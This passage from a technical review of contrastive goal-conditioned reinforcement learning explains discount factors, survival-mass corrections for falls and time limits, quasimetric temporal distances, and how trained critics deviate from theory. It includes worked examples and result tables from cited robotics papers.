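The discount factor also determines how much staying at the goal counts. Staying from step $T$ onwards contributes $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as much to the discounted occupancy as a single visit at step $T$. This factor can cancel from the score, as explained earlier, but it may not if the goal specifies only a position. For the robot that could run through a position at step 10 or arrive at step 20 and stay, the slower action has the higher occupancy only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.835.

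Some methods value only the first arrival at the goal. In *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026) report failures in agents that minimise their discounted waiting time when nothing after arrival counts. A simulated humanoid lunges at the target and falls over when it gets there, and a robot arm overshoots. They therefore count the goal as reached only when the agent has matched it for several steps in a row. With this change, their method did about as well as deep contrastive networks on manipulation tasks and two to eight times better on long-horizon locomotion.

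Contrastive agents should not need such a remedy in theory, because occupancy already rewards staying at the goal. But they also lunge and fall in practice, because of how episodes end.

### An exploration method with two discount factors

Most contrastive agents have one discount factor. C-TeC, the exploration method of Mohamed and colleagues, uses one for sampling future states in contrastive training and another for the policy's objective. Its experiments can therefore vary the score's time horizon without changing the policy's.

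C-TeC trains two encoders on recorded futures in the usual way. It then rewards the agent at each step with minus the score between the current state-action pair and a state from later in the same trajectory. If the score is exactly the log ratio, the average reward for an action is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{g\sim p(g\mid s,a)}\left[\log\frac{p(g\mid s,a)}{p(g)}\right]$$

This reward is never positive, and is closest to zero when the action reveals little about where the agent will end up. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm maximises the sum of these rewards. The agent has no goal to reach, and Mohamed and colleagues judge it by how many different places it visits.

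In the running example with $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward is −0.18 for "short" and −0.30 for "long", so the explorer prefers "short". With $\gamma = 0.3$, the rewards are −0.46 and −0.40, and it prefers "long". The preference switches at $\gamma = 0.5$, as it does for the agent seeking G, but in the opposite direction.

The best discount factor varied across the three robot environments that Mohamed and colleagues tested. A humanoid in a U-shaped maze explored more with smaller values. A four-legged robot in a larger maze explored faster with 0.91, but by the end of training it had explored about as much with the other values. For a robot arm that moves a cube between bins, 0.99 was best. In Craftax, a survival game that resembles a two-dimensional Minecraft, they used 0.3, which puts 97 per cent of the sampled futures within three steps.

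The method was not very sensitive to these choices. Mohamed and colleagues also tried drawing futures uniformly from the rest of the trajectory and raising $\gamma$ gradually to 0.99 during training. Every variant explored more than the competing methods in all three environments. We cannot tell from the sweep whether a smaller $\gamma$ helped the humanoid by making the score easier to learn or by making it a better exploration reward, since changing $\gamma$ affects both.

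### Why a longer look-ahead is harder to learn

In the running example, raising $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.999 does not change the best action for an agent seeking G. If a trained agent did worse at 0.999, the learning would have to be the cause.

One likely cause is that the differences between scores shrink as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If two actions are both certain to lead to the goal but one takes a step longer, their optimal scores differ by $-\log\gamma$, which is about 0.01 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.001 at $\gamma = 0.999$. Even a detour of 100 steps lowers the score by only about 0.1 at $\gamma = 0.999$, and a small error in the network can hide that difference.

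A smaller $\gamma$ has the opposite problem. At $\gamma = 0.99$, fewer than one positive in a hundred comes from 500 or more steps ahead. A wasted step still lowers the optimal score by 0.01, however distant the goal, but the network has little data from which to learn this for goals that far away.

Distant goals also make it harder to train the policy. In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) prove that a state further in the future never gives more information about the present action than a nearer one, if the recorded agent's behaviour depends only on its current state. In the running example, the state one step later always identifies the action, which gives 0.69 nats of information. A state two or more steps later gives only 0.22 nats, because both actions can lead to G. In real recordings, different actions also lead to the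 same later state when an agent corrects a mistake or can do the parts of a task in any order. For example, three objects can be placed in six different orders, all of which end in the same arrangement.

To measure the effect, Zhou and colleagues trained robot-arm policies on goals drawn with different values of $\gamma$. At test time, a planner with access to the solution gave every policy a series of nearby targets. Training on more distant goals made imitation policies much worse at reaching these targets, but had a smaller effect on policies trained by reinforcement learning. The targets were equally close in every test, so the decline cannot be due to distant goals being harder to reach. The policies had become less responsive to the goal and more responsive to the current state.

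Zhou and colleagues then trained the long-range policy to react to changes in the state the way a short-range policy would. This raised success on a three-cube task from 4 to 30 per cent without changing which goals the policy had to reach, which supports the view that the difficulty lies in learning. The result applies most directly to contrastive agents whose policies train on recorded future states, and it provides less evidence about the critic.

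*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) found that on complex, long tasks, many standard methods for learning from recorded data stopped improving well below the best possible performance, even with billion-scale datasets. Methods that shorten the horizon kept improving.

Park and colleagues tested the simplest remedy for distant goals, raising $\gamma$. They trained ordinary contrastive agents with values of 0.99, 0.995 and 0.999 on long-horizon tasks from a benchmark that includes large mazes and towers of cubes. Success rates stayed low at all three values. Their own method did much better with $\gamma = 0.99$ by planning a chain of waypoints. They suggest that a larger $\gamma$ makes it harder for the network to tell near goals from distant ones, which fits the shrinking differences between scores.

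A chain of waypoints also describes a distant future more precisely. In their model, each stage lasts 100 steps on average, so ten stages last 1,000 steps with a standard deviation of about 315. A single draw with $\gamma = 0.999$ has the same mean but a standard deviation of about 1,000.

But the experiment's result has two other possible explanations. The agents collected their own data, and an agent that never finds a finished tower cannot learn to build one at any $\gamma$. The episodes were also short. Training episodes for an eight-cube tower last 500 steps, and with $\gamma = 0.999$, 61 per cent of the step counts drawn from the start of such an episode would go past its end.

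### Scaling up a short future

Training can only sample future states from the recorded part of an episode. If $L$ steps remain after an anchor, the geometric weights on those steps add up to $1-\gamma^L$, and common implementations rescale them to add up to 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 10 steps left, the weights add up to about 0.1 before rescaling, so rescaling makes each remaining state count about ten times as much as it should. With 100 steps left, they add up to 0.63, and each state counts about 1.6 times as much as it should.

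Whether the missing weight matters depends on why the recording stopped. If the robot fell and the episode ended, it spent no more time at the goal, and the true occupancy is as small as the unscaled weights suggest. Li and colleagues, in *Arrive and Survive*, analyse this case. They define the survival mass of an action as

$$Z(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-1}\,P(T_f > k \mid s,a)$$

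where $T_f$ is the number of steps until failure. It is the probability that the agent is still going after a randomly drawn step count. The correct value of an action counts only visits to the goal before failure, so its values for all possible goals add up to $Z$ instead of 1.

The proof that ordinary training overestimates these values is short. For one recorded trajectory, let $\hat\mu_g$ be the total unscaled weight of the steps spent at $g$, and let $\hat Z = 1-\gamma^L$. Averaging $\hat\mu_g$ over trajectories gives the correct value. Ordinary training averages $\hat\mu_g/\hat Z$ instead, and because $\hat Z$ is at most 1,

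$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\hat\mu_g}{\hat Z}\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\hat\mu_g\big] = Q_g(s,a)$$

The shorter the trajectory, the larger the factor $1/\hat Z$.

Suppose that D in the running example is now a failure that ends the episode, and that the buffer does not store it as a future state. Recordings in which "short" fails then contain no future states, so every positive after "short" is G. "Short" therefore appears to reach G with probability 1 and ranks above "long", which has an occupancy of 0.9. Multiplying each value by the action's survival mass, which is 0.5 for "short" and 1 for "long", gives 0.5 and 0.9 and restores the correct order.

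Rescaling also explains why contrastive agents may lunge at a goal and fall. With $\gamma = 0.99$, suppose a robot reaches the goal area at step 10, stays for ten steps and falls at step 20. The correct occupancy of the goal area is 0.09, but rescaling raises it to 0.50. A careful approach that arrives at step 100 and stays has an occupancy of 0.37, about four times the correct value for the lunge. Ordinary training still ranks the lunge higher because it uses the rescaled value of 0.50.

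Li and colleagues also describe a vicious circle early in training, when most recordings end in a fall. Rescaling gives the last few states of these recordings full weight. The policy then learns to repeat actions that lead to such states, which produces more recordings that end in a fall.

### Why one correction is not enough

Safe-CRL, by Li and colleagues, makes two changes to contrastive training. It multiplies each anchor's InfoNCE loss by $1-\gamma^L$, so that short trajectories no longer count too much in the critic. It also trains a small network to estimate the survival mass $Z$, and adds $\log Z(s,a)$ to the score when training the policy. To train this network, they draw a step count for each anchor and label the anchor by whether the episode was still running after that many steps, so that the average label is the survival mass.

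The weighted loss alone does not solve the problem, because the critic still learns a distribution that sums to 1 for every action. To see how the corrections interact, suppose that when "short" fails, the agent spends one step on a ledge E and then falls. With $\gamma = 0.9$, that one-step future has a weight of 0.1.

| Estimated occupancy after "short" | G | E |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 0.50 | 0.05 |
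| No correction | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weighted loss only | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Survival mass only | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Without any correction, the value for G happens to be right, but the value for the ledge is ten times too high. Weighting the loss corrects the ratio of G to E but raises the value for G to 0.91, above the 0.9 for "long", so the agent would choose "short". Adding only the survival mass makes the value for G too low. Using both corrections gives the right values.

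Another solution would be to store failure as a state the agent never leaves, as the original example did with state D. Li and colleagues decided against this because the same failure state would follow many different anchors, which complicates the choice of negatives, and because nobody would command an agent to reach it. *ChronoSRL* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) avoids rescaling in a different way. It trains a network to predict whether the agent will be in the goal area at each later step, and after a fall it labels every remaining step in the window "no". Failed recordings of "short" then lower its value directly.

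Like the rest of the score, the survival mass is limited to describing the policy that collected the data. An action that used to end in a fall because the robot moved clumsily afterwards will look dangerous until newer recordings replace the old ones. Li and colleagues tried estimating survival by temporal-difference learning, which could in principle follow the current policy. This estimate remained competitive on the four-legged tasks they selected but did much worse on two others, so they kept the simpler one.

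### Results on twelve tasks

Li and colleagues compared Safe-CRL with the deep contrastive networks of Wang and Bortkiewicz on twelve simulated tasks. They made falls more common by reducing ground friction in the walking tasks and weakening some of the humanoid's motors. "Ant" is a four-legged robot, and the "Pitfall" tasks add areas that end the episode when the agent enters them. Episodes last at most 1,000 steps, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. Each cell gives the result for ordinary training, then for Safe-CRL, averaged over five runs.

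| Task | Steps at goal | Steps survived | Episodes that reach the goal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 1.9 → 2.0 | 555 → 632 | 82 → 83 |
| Car Goal | 2.2 → 2.4 | 465 → 550 | 74 → 80 |
| Ant Goal | 277 → 684 | 422 → 911 | 87 → 81 |
| Ant H-Maze | 391 → 413 | 587 → 796 | 58 → 54 |
| Ant Cross Maze | 216 → 314 | 426 → 785 | 56 → 46 |
| Ant Big Maze | 122 → 371 | 300 → 768 | 62 → 52 |
| Ant Big Pitfall | 117 → 452 | 295 → 821 | 73 → 63 |
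| Ant Hardest Pitfall | 109 → 348 | 491 → 847 | 42 → 51 |
| Humanoid Goal | 22 → 266 | 146 → 386 | 61 → 79 |
| Humanoid U-Maze | 0.6 → 200 | 130 → 374 | 6 → 32 |
| Humanoid Loop Pitfall | 14 → 493 | 121 → 638 | 54 → 68 |
| Humanoid Big Pitfall | 8 → 474 | 112 → 647 | 31 → 67 |

Safe-CRL survived longer and spent more time at the goal on every task, although the gain in time at the goal was small on Point Goal, Car Goal and Ant H-Maze. In Point Goal and Car Goal, the goal moves as soon as the agent reaches it, so no agent can stay at it for long.

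The humanoid improved most. On Humanoid Loop Pitfall, the ordinary agent reached the goal in more than half of its episodes but spent an average of only 14 steps there. The ant's results are more mixed, because on five of its six tasks Safe-CRL stayed at the goal longer on average but reached it in fewer episodes. Li and colleagues argue that the large gains in time at the goal outweigh this loss, which is true if the user wants the robot to stay at the goal, but not if it only needs to reach the goal once.

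Most of the improvement came from adding the survival mass to the policy's objective. In a separate test with smaller networks on Humanoid Goal, time at the goal was 14 steps with no correction, 28 with the weighted loss alone, 289 with the survival mass alone and 297 with both. On Ant Hardest Pitfall, the figures were 99, 113, 271 and 313, in the same order. Unlike in the example with the ledge, the weighted loss alone didn't make results worse, but it improved them only slightly.

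The theory fixes the coefficient of $\log Z$ at 1. Li and colleagues also tried 0.2 and 5. Larger coefficients generally made the agents survive longer, but the effect on reaching goals varied between tasks. A coefficient above 1 gives safety more weight than the occupancy does, so it changes the objective.

In the tasks where Li and colleagues varied the size of the networks, Safe-CRL with 8 layers did at least as well as ordinary training with 64, so greater depth did not make up for the correction that ordinary training lacks.

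### Time limits

Many episodes end because the simulator stops them after a fixed number of steps. The agent could have carried on, so the time it would later have spent at the goal is unknown, whereas after a failure that time is zero.

Rescaling is still a problem here because it makes the agent more impatient than its discount factor implies. Suppose that, in the running example, D is an ordinary state again and a time limit stops the recordings two steps after S. "Long" leads to W and then G, and the rescaled weights of these two steps are 0.53 and 0.47. G has an apparent occupancy of 0.47 after "long" and 0.5 after "short", so the agent prefers "short" even though its discount factor is 0.9.

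The problem grows as the look-ahead gets longer relative to the episode. If anchors are spread evenly over episodes of 1,000 steps, the recordings lack on average 10 per cent of the intended weight at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 63 per cent at $\gamma = 0.999$. Raising $\gamma$ without lengthening the episodes therefore extends the actual look-ahead much less than the formula $1/(1-\gamma)$ suggests.

Counting time limits as failures would wrongly link standing at the goal to failure, because a robot that reaches its goal and stands there safely is often still standing when time runs out. Li and colleagues avoid this by counting the agent as having survived whenever the drawn step count goes past a time limit. This can make the survival mass too high, since some of those agents would have fallen later. In the critic, they still weight the loss by $1-\gamma^L$ for episodes that end at a time limit,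 which stops the last few states from counting too much but cannot recover the unrecorded states.

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event to happen, has a standard way to use such incomplete records. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues train a network to predict the hazard $h(t)$, which is the probability of reaching the goal at step $t$ if the agent has not reached it before. A recording that reaches the goal at step $t$ contributes

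$$\log h(t) + \sum_{j<t}\log\big(1-h(j)\big)$$

to the log-likelihood. A recording that stops at step $c$ without reaching the goal contributes only the terms $\log(1-h(j))$ up to $c$, so it provides no evidence about later steps.

Suppose a time limit stops five of ten recordings of "long" after the first step, and the other five reach G at the second step. Counting the interrupted recordings as failures would give "long" a success rate of 50 per cent. The hazard at the second step is five arrivals out of the five recordings that got that far, so the estimated probability of reaching G is 1, which is correct. The estimate relies on the interruptions being unrelated to how well the agent was doing. This is usually true of a fixed time limit, but not of interruptions by a supervisor who stops the robot when it looks unsteady.

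## From scores to distances between states

The score compares an action with a goal, using a separate encoder for each. Researchers often want to compare two states instead, for example to choose a waypoint between them or to reward an agent for getting closer to a goal image. They can build a proper distance between states from the scores. Contrastive training alone gives no meaning to the more obvious measure, the distance between the two states' $\psi$ encodings.

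### Which comparisons the loss determines

Take a trained pair of encoders and any invertible matrix $A$. Replace $\psi$ by $A\psi$ and $\phi$ by $A^{-\top}\phi$, where $A^{-\top}$ is the inverse of $A$'s transpose. Then

$$\big(A^{-\top}\phi(s,a)\big)^{\top}A\,\psi(g) = \phi(s,a)^{\top}A^{-1}A\,\psi(g) = \phi(s,a)^{\top}\psi(g)$$

The scores stay the same, so the loss and the ranking of actions don't change. But the distance between two goal vectors changes from $\|\psi(g_1)-\psi(g_2)\|$ to $\|A(\psi(g_1)-\psi(g_2))\|$, and their inner product changes too.

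In the running example, let $\phi(\text{short})=(1,0)$ and $\phi(\text{long})=(0,1)$, so that each goal's vector lists its two scores, with −5 in place of −∞. The vector for G is then 4.7 from the vector for the waypoint W and 5.4 from the vector for the dead end D. Doubling the first entry of every goal vector and halving the first entry of every action vector leaves all six scores unchanged. However, W is then 9.3 from G and D is 5.6 from G, so the goal's nearest neighbour is now the dead end instead of the waypoint.

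For InfoNCE, this freedom is almost the only one at the exact optimum. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) reviews a theorem on models that turn inner products into probabilities, including contrastive predictive coding. If two such models give the same probabilities and their vectors span the whole space, an invertible matrix relates their encoders, up to adding a fixed vector to every $\psi(g)$. Adding that vector shifts all of an anchor's scores equally, and InfoNCE leaves this offset free.

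Real training runs stop short of the optimum, so their encoders can differ more. Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of models with almost identical probabilities, but no matrix could map one model's vectors onto the other's. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, a 2026 paper by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, shows that the vectors must be close to linearly related if the scores are close, including those of very unlikely pairs. Similar probabilities are weak evidence that the scores are close, because a large change in the score of a very unlikely pair hardly affects the probabilities.

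Some information about pairs of goals does not depend on $A$. If two goals have identical vectors, every action has the same score for both. The goals therefore tend to follow the same actions, but this doesn't mean that one leads to the other. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent through one of two one-way doors. The rooms behind the doors have the same score for every action before the toss, but the agent can never get from one room to the other.

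*Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) describes a goal by its distances from all other states, which depend only on how the environment works. This avoids the arbitrary geometry in principle, but in practice the method approximates the description with the goal vector from an inner-product value function and passes that vector to the policy as an input. The choice of $A$ matters less for this use, because the policy network can learn to read the vectors in any coordinates. The method consistently improved results across 20 simulated tasks.

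### Unit-length vectors and shared encoders

If every vector must have length 1, and the vectors point in enough different directions, $A$ can only be a rotation or a reflection. Neither changes the distance between two goal vectors, so the scores determine that distance. But the distance still may not reflect how many steps the agent takes to get from one place to another. For example, suppose an agent always walks clockwise round a ring. Its goal vectors can lie on a circle in the same order as the places, with each $\phi$ turned slightly clockwise towards the places that come next. The goal vectors for the place just ahead and the place just behind are then equally far from the goal vector for the agent's current place, although the agent reaches the first in one step and the second only after almost a full lap.

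Using one encoder for both inputs has a similar drawback, because it makes the score from $s$ to $g$ equal the score from $g$ to $s$. That is correct only if the recordings contain as much discounted traffic from $s$ to $g$ as from $g$ to $s$. In the running example, W leads to G but G never leads to W. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021) gives conditions under which contrastive training recovers the hidden variables behind the data, and for some metrics it recovers them up to order, signs and scales. The conditions include a uniform distribution of the variables. They also require the probability of a positive to depend on the same symmetric metric as the loss, which it does not when routes are one-way.

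A compromise is to compute one encoder from the other with a learned matrix, $\phi(s)=M\psi(s)$. If the score is an inner product, the geometry is still not fixed, because $M$ can absorb any change to $\psi$. *MoMo* (Syed, Parimi and Williams, 2026) instead uses the score $-\tfrac12\|M\psi(s)-\psi(g)\|^2$, which, apart from special cases, leaves only rotations and reflections free. Its planner needs a fixed geometry because it infers a chain of vectors between the start and the goal, then looks up the recorded state whose $\psi$ is nearest to each vector.

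### Subtracting the goal's own score

Another approach works from the scores and ignores the vectors' geometry. The negated score is small when the goal tends to follow, but it is not a distance. An agent at G stays there, so G's occupancy from G is 1 and its score with itself is $\log(1/0.7) = 0.36$. The distance from G to itself would then be −0.36 rather than 0, and it would change with how common G is in the data.

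Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, remove both problems by subtracting the score from the goal's own score:

$$d(s,a,g) = \log\frac{p(g\mid g)}{p(g)} - \log\frac{p(g\mid s,a)}{p(g)} = \log\frac{p(g\mid g)}{p(g\mid s,a)}$$

Here $p(g \mid g)$ is the occupancy of the goal for an agent that is already there. The marginal cancels, as would any other baseline that depends only on the goal. In the running example, the distance to G is $0.36-0.25 = 0.11$ for "long" and $0.36-(-0.34) = 0.69$ for "short". If the negatives are G, D and W in equal numbers, the score for "long" rises to 0.99 and G's own score to 1.10, so the distance is still 0.11.

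The subtraction also removes the arbitrary function of the goal that the reversed InfoNCE loss leaves in the score. It does not remove the offset that ordinary InfoNCE leaves for each anchor, because the two scores being subtracted have different anchors. Myers and colleagues therefore train with the sum of the ordinary and reversed losses.

For a single goal, the distance ranks actions exactly as the score does. Unlike scores, distances can also be compared across goals, and they satisfy a rule that a network can use.

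### Delay and risk in one number

Under the conditions that let the occupancy split into factors for arriving and staying, the factor for staying cancels, which leaves

$$d(s,a,g) = -\log \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T-1}\big]$$

where $T$ is the step at which the agent first arrives. If it is certain to arrive at step $k$ and stays there, the distance is $(k-1)$ times $-\log\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, each step of delay adds 0.105, so "long", which arrives at step 2, has a distance of 0.11.

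"Short" arrives at step 1 or never, and its distance of 0.69 comes entirely from the chance of never arriving. A certain arrival between the seventh and eighth steps would have the same distance, so the distance alone does not distinguish the two cases.

The distance also differs from the average arrival time. Suppose an action arrives at step 1 half the time and at step 21 otherwise. The average is 11 steps, but the distance is 0.58, the same as for certain arrival between steps 6 and 7. Discounting gives the late arrival little weight, so a route with a variable duration has a smaller distance than a fixed-duration route with the same average. The distance for "short" is finite even though its average arrival time is infinite.

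### The triangle inequality with random transitions

Myers and colleagues count time from the present state instead of the next one, which adds one step, or $-\log\gamma$, to the distance between any two different states. Counting from the present also makes $p(g\mid g)$ at least $1-\gamma$. Otherwise, a state such as W, which the agent leaves and never revisits, would have zero occupancy from itself, and the subtraction would be meaningless.

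Their definition for two states also takes the best policy for each goal:

$$d(s,g) = \min_{\pi}\ \log\frac{p^{\pi}(g\mid g)}{p^{\pi}(g\mid s)} = -\log\,\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\gamma^{T}\big]$$

This is a quasimetric, a distance that can differ between the two directions. It is never negative, is zero only from a state to itself, and obeys the triangle inequality $d(s,g) \le d(s,w) + d(w,g)$ for any waypoint $w$.

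The proof of the inequality rests on a simple observation: one way to reach $g$ is to go to $w$ first. An agent can follow the best policy for $w$ and switch to the best policy for $g$ when it arrives. The two travel times add up, so their discounts multiply, and the expected discount for the whole trip is at least

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T_{s\to w}}\big]\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T_{w\to g}}\big]$$

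The best policy for $g$ does at least as well as this combination. The combined policy has to remember whether it has visited $w$, but for a single goal some policy without memory is always just as good. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum and gives the inequality. The argument also holds when transitions are random.

In the running example, S is 0.105 from W, W is 0.105 from G, and S is 0.21 from G, so the two sides are equal. They differ when chance determines whether the agent passes through the waypoint. In an example from the paper, state 1 leads to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability, and both lead to state 4. With $\gamma=0.9$, the distances are 0.80 from 1 to 2 and 0.11 from 2 to 4, but only 0.21 from 1 to 4, because the agent can also reach 4 through 3.

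The theory assumes discrete states. In a continuous space, counting the current time step would put a spike of infinite density at the agent's current state. The distance is infinite when the agent cannot reach the goal.

### Building the inequality into a network

Distances computed from frequencies may violate the triangle inequality when the recordings come from several commanded goals. In the earlier example, some recordings run from A through W to D and others from B through W to G. If both kinds are equally common and every move takes one step, the distance from A to W is 0.11 and the distance from W to G is 0.80. The inequality would limit the distance from A to G to 0.90, but G never follows A in the data, so the recorded distance is infinite.

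A network that can only represent quasimetrics has to resolve this conflict. Myers and colleagues use a metric residual network, which computes

$$d(x,y) = \max_i\ \max\big(0,\ h_i(x)-h_i(y)\big) + \|u(x)-u(y)\|$$

where $h$ and $u$ are learned functions that both inputs share. The first term can differ between directions. If some $h_i$ is 20 higher at G than at W, going from G to W costs at least 20, while that entry adds nothing to the cost of going from W to G. Both terms obey the triangle inequality whatever the learned functions are. A comparison between two encoded states now has a meaning, because the architecture makes both use the same functions.

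The 2024 paper describes two ways to train this network. The one-step version writes the score as $c(g)-d(s,a,g)$, trains both parts with the contrastive loss, and then discards $c(g)$. The two-step version first trains ordinary inner products and subtracts the goal's own score. It then fits the quasimetric network to the result, raising distances between random pairs while keeping distances between true pairs close to or below their contrastive values. In the example with A and B, this constraint on true pairs keeps the recorded legs short, which limits the distance from A to G.

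Myers and colleagues tested this on a two-dimensional navigation task with four types of one-way trajectories, where reaching many of the goals required combining different types. Their agent reached about 80 per cent of goals, compared with about 50 per cent for the best earlier method. The contrastive baseline used the same features but no quasimetric network, so the improvement over that baseline came from the quasimetric network. On the two largest AntMaze datasets, the one-step version succeeded on 68 and 75 per cent of attempts, compared with 49 and 54 per cent for the contrastive baseline. All the methods used fairly small networks of similar size.

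### From recorded behaviour to the best behaviour

The definition takes a minimum over policies, but contrastive training estimates the distance for the policy that collected the data. The triangle inequality alone does not remove this difference, since the distances for a single fixed policy also satisfy it. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) adds two conditions in a method called temporal metric distillation.

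One condition sets the distance from a state to each of its own state-action pairs to zero. By the triangle inequality, $d(s,g)$ can then be no larger than $d((s,a),g)$ for any action, so the state is as close to the goal as its best action makes it. The other condition links an action to its possible next states:

$$e^{-d((s,a),g)} = \gamma\;\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[e^{-d(s',g)}\big]$$

Ordinary contrastive training ranks "short" above "long" in the version of the running example where recorded agents at W turned towards G only half the time. The new conditions correct this ranking. The best action at W leads straight to G, so W is 0.11 from G, and "long" is therefore 0.21 from G. "Short" is 0.80 away, because the formula averages its two outcomes, which the agent cannot choose between. Myers and colleagues prove that applying the conditions repeatedly gives the optimal distance if the data cover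 all states and actions. In practice, they add the conditions to the contrastive loss with a tuned weight.

An older method, quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL), handles chance differently. It makes all distances as large as possible while requiring every recorded transition to have a length of at most one step. In predictable environments, these distances are shortest-path lengths. In the running example, however, a single lucky "short" would put G one step from S, because QRL treats a chance outcome as one the agent can choose.

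The table gives success rates in per cent from the 2025 paper. "Stitch" datasets contain only short trajectories, and the teleport mazes have random transitions.

| Dataset | Temporal metric distillation | 2024 method | Contrastive | QRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze, long trajectories | 82 | 84 | 83 | 75 |
| Ant, large maze, stitch | 37 | 29 | 11 | 18 |
| Humanoid, large maze, stitch | 23 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
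| Point, teleport maze, stitch | 29 | 16 | 4 | 9 |
| Ant, teleport maze, exploratory | 50 | 0.2 | 20 | 2 |

The quasimetric methods have little advantage where the recordings already contain long routes, and a larger one where the agent must combine short pieces. The new conditions matter most on the exploratory teleport data, where the 2024 method almost always failed. A version of implicit value learning without a quasimetric reached 44 per cent on the point maze, so a quasimetric is not essential for such mazes.

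Linking only neighbouring states passes information slowly over long routes. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Myers and colleagues, 2025) therefore also links each action to states many steps later in the same recording. On the giant humanoid maze with stitch data, this succeeded 26.5 per cent of the time, while using only single steps never succeeded. Linking distant states makes the method depend somewhat on the data-collecting policy again, because that policy chose the actions in between. The paper therefore proves that the learned policy is at least as good as the data-collecting one, but not that it is the best possible.

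*Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (Yamada, Pence and Singh, 2026) improves on QRL for predictable systems by estimating which movements a short sequence of controls can produce. For example, a car cannot move directly sideways, but it can shift sideways by turning and driving back and forth. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) extends the distance of Myers and colleagues to teams, with a separate distance for each agent.

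*Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) warns that multistep quasimetric methods can be sensitive when the assumed structure does not fit the problem. This mismatch is likely when goals specify only a position. For example, a robot may reach a waypoint quickly by lunging at it, and may get from there to the goal quickly if it starts out standing. If the lunge ends in a fall, the robot cannot combine the two, but the triangle inequality still implies that there is a short route through the waypoint.

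*NFTR* (2026) relies on the inequality without requiring accurate distances. It uses the slack, $d(s,w)+d(w,g)-d(s,g)$, to judge how much of a detour a waypoint $w$ would be. In a random environment, chance can also create slack. In the four-state example above, state 2 has a slack of 0.69 on the way from 1 to 4, although going through it takes no extra steps.

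## How closely trained networks match the theory

The results so far describe a critic at the exact minimum of its loss, which no trained network reaches. The evidence on how much this matters can seem contradictory. Trained critics can rank actions for a single goal poorly, although the theory guarantees a correct ranking at that minimum. Yet policies trained with such critics reach goals that other methods miss.

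### Three orderings

*Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering*, a July 2026 study by Ayushman Singh and a co-author, separates three ways of testing a score:

- Goal retrieval keeps the state and action fixed and checks whether a true future state scores higher than a random one.
- Progress ordering compares different situations and checks whether the score rises as the goal gets closer in time.
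- Action ordering keeps the state and goal fixed and checks whether better actions score higher.

As noted earlier, contrastive training practises goal retrieval, but the agent needs action ordering.

The researchers trained critics on eight OGBench tasks, four in navigation and four in manipulation. The probability that a true future state outscored a random one was between 0.96 and 1.00, where guessing would give 0.5. To test progress on the navigation tasks, they took 3,000 pairs of states up to 60 steps apart and calculated Kendall's rank correlation between score and closeness, which is roughly the share of comparisons in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The correlation for the inner product was between 0.22 and 0.27 in three mazes and slightly negative on a task where a four-legged robot moves a ball. It ranged from −0.10 to 0.06 for cosine scores and from 0.49 to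 0.79 for a temporal-difference critic.

A low progress correlation does not prove that the critic is inaccurate, because even perfect scores are not comparable between goals. For example, an agent might visit one place once, on the next step, and another place once, 30 steps from now. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the later place scores 2.7 higher if it is 20 times rarer in the data. The temporal-difference critic has an advantage in this test because its training target falls steadily as the number of steps to the goal increases.

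### Why retrieval is easier

The optimal score splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)} = \log\frac{p(g \mid s)}{p(g)} + \log\frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{p(g \mid s)}$$

Here $p(g \mid s)$ is the occupancy averaged over the actions recorded in state $s$. The first part is the same for every action, so only the second affects the agent's choice. But the first part may be enough for retrieval. A robot in one corner of a maze is usually still near it a few seconds later, whatever it does next. A network that ignored the action could therefore pick out most true futures.

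Korniak and colleagues trained such a critic on recordings of a robot arm moving a cube, and it picked the true future from a batch about 57 per cent of the time. Including one action added only 4.5 percentage points, as mentioned earlier, but the policy depends entirely on that gain because it compares actions within a single state. An error that barely changes the loss can therefore be large compared with the differences between actions. Matching the walls had a similar effect in the Sokoban experiments of Ziarko and colleagues.

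### How search finds the critic's errors

Some robot controllers generate many candidate actions and execute the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-$K$ selection, where $K$ is the number of candidates. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the candidates the generator produces are bad actions that the critic wrongly scores above everything else. The agent takes one of them whenever the pool contains at least one, which happens with probability

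$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If $p$ is 0.01, an agent that picks a candidate at random makes this mistake 1 per cent of the time. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 candidates raises this to 15 per cent, with 64 candidates it is 47 per cent, and with 256 it is 92 per cent. If the critic is accurate, the same formula gives the benefit of searching, since a pool of 256 has a 92 per cent chance of containing one of the best 1 per cent of actions. Whether more candidates help therefore depends on whether the actions with the very highest scores are good ones, even when the critic is accurate for 99 per cent of actions.

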